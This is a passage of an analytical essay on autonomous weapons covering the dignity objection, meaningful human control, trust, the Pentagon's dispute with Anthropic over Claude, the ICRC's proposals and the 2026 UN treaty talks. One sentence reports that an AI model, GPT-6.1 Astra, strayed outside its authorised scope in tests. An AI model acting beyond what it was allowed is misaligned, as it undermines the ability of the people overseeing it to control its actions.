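Sparrow wants someone to answer for each death partly out of respect for the dead. Other critics think that a machine's choice to kill someone would be disrespectful even if a person accepted the blame. They argue that anyone who kills a human being ought at least to recognise that he is ending a life and needs a good reason. A machine can't do this, on their view, because it can only match a shape or a signal to a profile. Killing a man this way treats him as an object that fits a description, which they think violates his dignity however accurate the description is. Asaro similarly says that we can't justify delegating the authority to kill to something that isn't a moral and legal agent.

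Mines and stray shells already kill people, and neither can grasp the value of a life. According to Asaro, an American Harpoon missile went astray in a test in the 1980s, homed in on a merchant ship and killed people aboard. Their deaths were terrible, but it would be odd to say that the missile had failed to respect the people it killed.

Mines are a poor example for defenders of autonomous weapons, because most countries have renounced anti-personnel mines. Sparrow objects to mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. The shell is a better example. A gunner chooses the target and accepts the danger to people near it, so he does the killing, with the shell as his instrument.

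The dispute therefore depends on whether an autonomous weapon does the killing itself, like a gunner, or is only the means by which officers kill, like a shell. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) concedes that the strongest form of the objection works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means, whether it shows disrespect depends on convention. Neither burying nor burning the dead is disrespectful in itself, for example, but a conqueror who deliberately burned the dead of a people who bury them would insult the bereaved. Sparrow thinks an objection based on convention is still enough to justify prohibiting the weapons.

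That seems too strong if the weapons would save many lives. A woman whose son died because a soldier panicked would have a serious complaint against an army that kept a safer machine in storage out of respect for her son. Conventions can also change, and people may come to regard these weapons as they now regard guided missiles.

The objection is more convincing against some uses than others. A Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile doesn't select a person. A weapon that destroys tanks will kill their crews, but it selects them as part of a military machine. A weapon that searches a town for men who match a profile selects human beings as such, which critics find most degrading. This is awkward for Arkin, because his short list of suitable missions includes clearing rooms and countering snipers, which both involve hunting people. His other category, high-intensity war between states, would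 include many attacks on ships, tanks and radars.

### Human control without approving every shot

Many people who worry about these weapons would accept them under meaningful human control, which means that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be held responsible for it. Cummings found the phrase too vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify what such control requires.

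Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On this theory, the process that leads someone to act must respond to reasons, and it must be her own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to do it, so he isn't responsible for staying inside. Someone under hypnosis may respond to reasons, but the process that leads her to act isn't her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which soldiers and officers act, and adapt both requirements to it.

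Their tracking condition requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose an officer wants to destroy a building unless there are children inside. In a wide range of circumstances, the weapon must hold fire if there are children and must not report children who aren't there. They describe a program that could tell wolves from huskies in photographs only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. Like the skin program that responded to surgical ink, it gave the right answers without tracking the relevant facts.

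Under their tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others can rightly blame her for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but thinks the weapon is better than it is. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even though the programmers and commander have all the necessary knowledge between them. On Hawley's account, the officer behind the second fatal Patriot shootdown similarly fell short by commanding launchers without realising what they would do.

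Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. Asaro disagrees and wants people to control each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an officer can be in control at a distance, but that following NATO's targeting procedures is not enough to put her in control. She would have to be able to judge whether the weapon could obey the law on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time, and a procedure that requires her to consider these questions does not give her that ability. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also treats control as something that several people exercise over a long period, including before the weapon is used.

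By this standard a reliable weapon isn't enough, because even a very efficient one is out of control if nobody understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Control isn't enough either, because it ensures that someone is guilty of a crime but doesn't prevent the crime. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out a massacre may meet both conditions for control, since the weapon does what he wants and he knows he is to blame.

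Sparrow's aircraft would fail the tracking condition, since it killed prisoners for reasons its commanders would presumably have rejected. The account therefore deals with his example by ruling out such a weapon. For simpler weapons, it identifies someone it would be fair to blame. It is less helpful on the question of dignity, because it treats the weapon as an instrument that carries out human reasons, which the critics deny.

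### Whether control leaves room for trust

For Nguyen and Ferrario, trusting something means no longer questioning it, or at least checking it less. But an officer in control of a weapon has to know what it can do and notice when that changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the concern that people who depend on computers for their decisions come to feel less responsible for those decisions. Roff warns that a commander may trust a weapon enough to send it to do something it can't. In either case, the officer's trust could cause the tracing condition to fail.

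McFarland looks for a solution in research on how organisations are run. Some researchers think trust and control are substitutes, so a manager who trusts her staff needs fewer formal rules. Others think each can support the other. McFarland suggests that the law should set limits on what a weapon may do, but interfere no more than necessary in how the weapon stays within them. McFarland also suggests that designers should make sure operators never need to trust the weapon beyond those limits.

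This works well for limits that don't depend on the weapon's judgement. If a weapon carries fuel for 20 kilometres, an officer doesn't have to trust it not to attack a town 50 kilometres away. She can then trust it inside the area she has chosen. But the most important limit is that it must not attack civilians, and that depends on its ability to recognise them, which she still has to trust. McFarland recognises part of this difficulty when he says that lawmakers would have to express legal limits in terms that suit trust between people and machines. A maximum error rate would be one such term. However, the law forbids soldiers to attack civilians and doesn't set a permitted error rate.

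Trust and control conflict less if most of the checking happens before the launch. Devitt compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. Neither can guide the arrow after releasing it, but Devitt thinks only the expert has meaningful control over it. Similarly, an officer who has studied a weapon's test results and the area it will search can reasonably stop questioning it during a mission. She has to question it again before the next mission, and whenever the software or the enemy's tactics change. If she trusted it without ever thinking about it, as the clinic staff trusted their skin program, she would lose control of it even if she could switch it off at any moment.

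### What better engineering could change

If engineers halved the weapon's error rate, Arkin's case for using it would become stronger, and fewer people would die in ways nobody foresaw. Engineers could also make it easier to hold someone responsible. Taddeo and Blanchard recommend models that people can interpret directly, and records of how a weapon was developed and bought. If the weapon also recorded what it had detected, an officer could give the relatives of those killed at least part of the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve.

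Armies and governments would also have to decide who answers for the weapon, give that person the training and the freedom to refuse to use it, and change any law that required an intention nobody had. Better engineering could even widen the responsibility gap, because a more capable weapon might find its own ways of achieving its goals, and the officer who launched it would then understand less of what it was doing. Engineers can avoid this by building less adaptable weapons, but armies may resist because, as Sparrow points out, weapons that have to wait for people will be at a disadvantage against weapons that don't.

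The objection from dignity would apply just as strongly to a reliable weapon, because it does not depend on the weapon making mistakes. Engineers could fully answer it only by building a machine that understood what a life is worth, and that machine might itself be someone it would be wrong to send to war. An army can avoid the most convincing form of the objection by never using autonomous weapons to hunt individual people, which would limit their use without banning them all. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also opposes a ban, but does not claim that armies ought, all things considered, to use the weapons.

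## What governments and developers accept as grounds for trust

An army might stop using autonomous weapons to hunt people because a treaty forbids it, its own government forbids it, or the company that makes the software refuses to supply it. In 2026 states argued about the first two in Geneva, while the Pentagon and an American AI company fought over the third in court. They disagreed about which weapons to allow and about what would make it reasonable to trust one.

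### Commanders' judgment and existing law

The United States relies mainly on its commanders and on the law they already must obey. Directive 3000.09, which also contains the Pentagon's testing rules, requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

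The American requirement of "appropriate" human judgment suits the Phalanx gun, because a ship's captain uses her judgment when she switches it to automatic as missiles approach. But "appropriate" sets no minimum for that judgment. By Hawley's account, the officer behind the second fatal Patriot shootdown also exercised judgment, but without the understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. The American phrase requires only a design that leaves room for his judgment, although the directive's other rules, such as those on training, may help inform it.

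*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to write a minimum level of human involvement into law. It accepts that autonomy is valuable when commanders have to decide quickly or an enemy has cut communications. But it argues that these are also the conditions in which current AI models are most dangerously fragile and operators are most inclined to defer to them.

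The American and Russian governments also say that existing law is enough and no new treaty is needed. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for special restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It wanted each state to decide how people should control them. (The meeting's record, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is an unofficial automatic transcript.) Other states reply that the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines, which may leave gaps in accountability, as the Dutch chair of the Geneva talks told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

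Existing law covers these weapons, but it mostly prohibits certain actions by attackers and doesn't specify how much an officer must know about a weapon's error rate before launching it. The United States partly accepts this, since it told the September meeting that states still had to work out how existing rules apply and when to review a modified weapon again. The dispute is therefore more about who should supply the detail than whether the law needs it. According to Reuters, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

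The Pentagon takes a similar view of its suppliers. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to ensure it could use commercial AI for any lawful purpose. If the law and commanders' judgment are enough to make a use acceptable, a supplier has no reason to add its own limits.

### A developer that doubted its own product

According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon sought to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that frontier AI systems, the most capable models, were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons.

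This reason is about the machine and could stop applying. If a later model were reliable enough, Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse, such as the objection from dignity. It would also have to say how reliable a model must be. One possible standard is Cummings's, that a weapon must be significantly better than people in similar circumstances.

AI agents' weak track records support Anthropic's claim for now, and so do OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, in which the model strayed outside its authorised scope. A weapon that did the same might attack outside the area its commander had chosen.

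The Pentagon denied that it wanted weapons without human involvement, but said that a supplier could not have a veto over lawful uses of its product. In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to a Reuters report that Newsmax carried as *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

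The Pentagon's denial doesn't remove Anthropic's worry. People activate even autonomous weapons, so a department could truthfully say it wants no weapons without human involvement and still want weapons that choose their own targets.

Anthropic's claim about reliability doesn't rebut the Pentagon's argument either, because even if Claude isn't fit to control a weapon, Anthropic isn't necessarily the one who should decide that. Armies test rifles and decide for themselves when the rifles are good enough. Voters can also remove a government that uses bad weapons, but not a company's chief executive.

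Anthropic's best reply is that developers often know more about a model's faults than buyers do. Cummings wants manufacturers to certify their weapons' designs, and a certificate means little unless the manufacturer is free to withhold it. But a manufacturer could withhold its certificate and still let the army use the product at its own risk, whereas Anthropic wanted to prevent the use altogether. A company can defend that more easily if it expects its product to kill the wrong people than if it merely disagrees with government policy, so Anthropic's defense depends largely on whether its claim about reliability is true.

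### What the courts decided

In late February 2026 Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal determination on 3 March. He issued orders under two laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage. According to the Reuters report, the government had never before publicly applied these laws to an American company. Anthropic challenged the orders in separate courts, saying that Hegseth was punishing it for its opinions and had given it no chance to respond. The government said it had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's views on safety.

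In California, a federal judge blocked one of the orders on 26 March, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her ruling and says the ruling is still in effect.

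In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other order and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing things the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

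On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same judges or by the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties supported the request. They said that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found reasons for it afterwards, and that developers would be less willing to build safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for safeguards it disliked. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case,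 because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

These rulings don't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic doubted that it was, but the D.C. Circuit considered whether the Pentagon could reasonably distrust Anthropic. On the third view of trust, both doubts matter because soldiers who depend on software also depend on whoever can change it. The government told the court that Anthropic's restrictions might disable military systems during operations. If software blocked a soldier's order during a battle, the soldier would certainly think it had failed, but a civilian in the line of fire might be glad.

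Henderson distinguishes between restrictions that a company discloses and those that it hides or might add later without warning. An army can plan around a disclosed limit or buy something else. Disclosure also does roughly what Danks wants from developers, which is to tell users where their systems won't work. Hidden or later restrictions would be a much better reason for distrust. The court's majority worried about later changes, and the judges disagreed over whether a company that had been open about its limits gave the Pentagon enough reason to fear such changes.

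### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest.

The first ban is based on predictability, much like Anthropic's refusal. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a rule against using an autonomous weapon whose effects can't be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The rule would probably allow a Phalanx gun on the open sea but not a weapon that adapted its plans as it searched a town. Engineers could make the second weapon acceptable by making it more predictable, and a commander might be able to do so by limiting its mission.

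The ban on targeting people has no such exception and would apply to any weapon triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty banning those mines. The ban would still allow a weapon that recognised tanks to attack them, even if this killed their crews.

In 2021 the ICRC based this ban partly on ethical considerations, which resemble the objection from dignity. In its 2026 paper it argues mostly from risk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which using autonomous weapons against people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law, because the weapons might attack civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces would use the weapons where the law allows killing only as a last resort,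 and that criminals and armed groups would get hold of them.

If better engineering let a machine recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier as well as a person can, the first argument would be much weaker. But the fear of misuse would grow, since a machine that reliably finds and kills particular people would be very useful to a criminal gang or to a government that wanted to shoot protesters. Only the ethical argument would still apply to a perfectly accurate weapon that never left the hands of a scrupulous army. Someone who rejects that argument could still support the ban because few armies are scrupulous and weapons spread.

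For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. These remain military objects regardless of who is near them. Other things become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them or where they are. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. An officer might approve an attack on the bus while the soldiers were aboard, and an autonomous weapon might carry out the attack after they had left.

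A weapon restricted to tanks could still mistake a tractor for one, and tractors may far outnumber tanks. The restriction would also have a military disadvantage, because autonomous weapons couldn't attack farm trucks carrying an enemy's shells, though soldiers still could. But it would make the officer's task easier, since she would only have to know whether the weapon recognises tanks, not how people will be using every bus on the road when it arrives.

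### What the experts' report requires

The Group of Governmental Experts agreed on its final report in Geneva on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report lists possible elements of a future agreement on autonomous weapons, without saying whether that agreement should be a treaty.

The final report requires less on reliability than an earlier draft did. According to the ICRC, a July draft required testing in realistic and varied conditions, and required the functions with which a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also required weapons to be explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and names Russia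 and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version also left out ethical considerations, which removes an obvious place to raise the argument from dignity.

The report still requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, as the chair explained to the September meeting. Deleting explainability may matter least, since on Durán and Formanek's view an officer can trust a weapon that nobody can explain if she has evidence that it is reliable. But she can hardly know what effects to expect from an unpredictable weapon, so the remaining requirement may imply some of what states deleted, though a government will find this easier to deny now that the words are gone.

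Stricter wording would not have solved the problem of testing. Stop Killer Robots warned in comments on a draft that realistic simulations can indicate how weapons will behave only for simpler weapons, meaning those that always respond the same way to the same input. After the report was adopted, the French delegate said that experts still had to discuss the technical details of testing and what to do about weapons that change their own mission parameters.

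The report says that "control and human judgment" are needed to comply with the law. The phrase combines the campaigners' term, "control", with the American one, "judgment", and the United States praised the result. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye gave its own interpretation, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript: the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct control, and a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised beforehand. An officer could apparently satisfy this interpretation by approving a mission in the morning and learning in the evening what the weapon had attacked. Panama regretted that the report no longer included guidance on how to apply judgment and control in practice. States that agree on the phrase may therefore disagree about whether a given officer is in control.

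In a December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS told states to take measures against automation bias "as much as possible". When the chair presented the final report, he spoke of a broad range of measures to reduce risk but did not name automation bias. In any case, the draft's instruction was so vague that a state could claim to follow it by giving operators a lecture. A more useful rule would require armies to measure how well their operators catch a system's mistakes.

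Even that rule would help only when an operator reviews targets before an attack. With an autonomous weapon, the danger is that the operator trusts it too much when deciding to launch it, so an army would have to test that decision too. The army could describe missions to officers, including some for which the weapon is known to be unsuitable, and see which ones they approve.

### Why there is still no treaty

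The Review Conference of the weapons convention met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report, and ended early on Saturday 21 November after five days of talks. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

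Many states supported a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, says that about 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations.

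At the September meeting, Austria argued mainly that armies were adopting the technology too quickly to allow more delay, and that the law would weaken if every state interpreted it for itself. South Africa said that after more than ten years of talks, it would be hard to justify going back to discussion alone. Panama doubted that repeating the same discussions was worth the cost, and suggested limiting any further talks of that kind to five days. Switzerland wanted a treaty but would accept a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

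India preferred to continue structured discussions, saying that the technology is still changing, that rules shouldn't stigmatise it or impede legitimate research, and that states face different threats. Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding agreement and said that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. That is understandable for a country with an arms industry, but it would leave outsiders dependent on what governments choose to say about their weapons.

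The point about changing technology is a stronger objection to detailed technical rules than to rules about results. A treaty could forbid weapons with unpredictable effects without mentioning any kind of software, so new kinds of software would not make it obsolete. India's point about different threats is harder to answer, because a country that expects massed missile attacks needs automatic defences more than one with peaceful neighbours. But the ICRC's proposals would allow such defences, since missiles are military by nature.

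A treaty would also give people outside an army a reason for trust that national guidelines can't. If trust depends on commitments, as Katherine Hawley thinks, a state that follows only its own guidelines gives other countries little reason to trust it. It has promised them nothing and can change the guidelines whenever it likes, as President Trump's order to update Directive 3000.09 showed. But other countries would also have little reason to trust a promise that nobody could check. A drone flown by a pilot may look the same as one that chooses its own targets, and a software update could turn one into the other.

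States that want a ban could write their own treaty. Governments that wanted to abolish anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only restrictions. Most countries have joined that treaty, but the United States and Russia have not. South Africa wants binding rules but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention includes countries with very different military capabilities. A separate treaty could be stricter, but it would probably not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.
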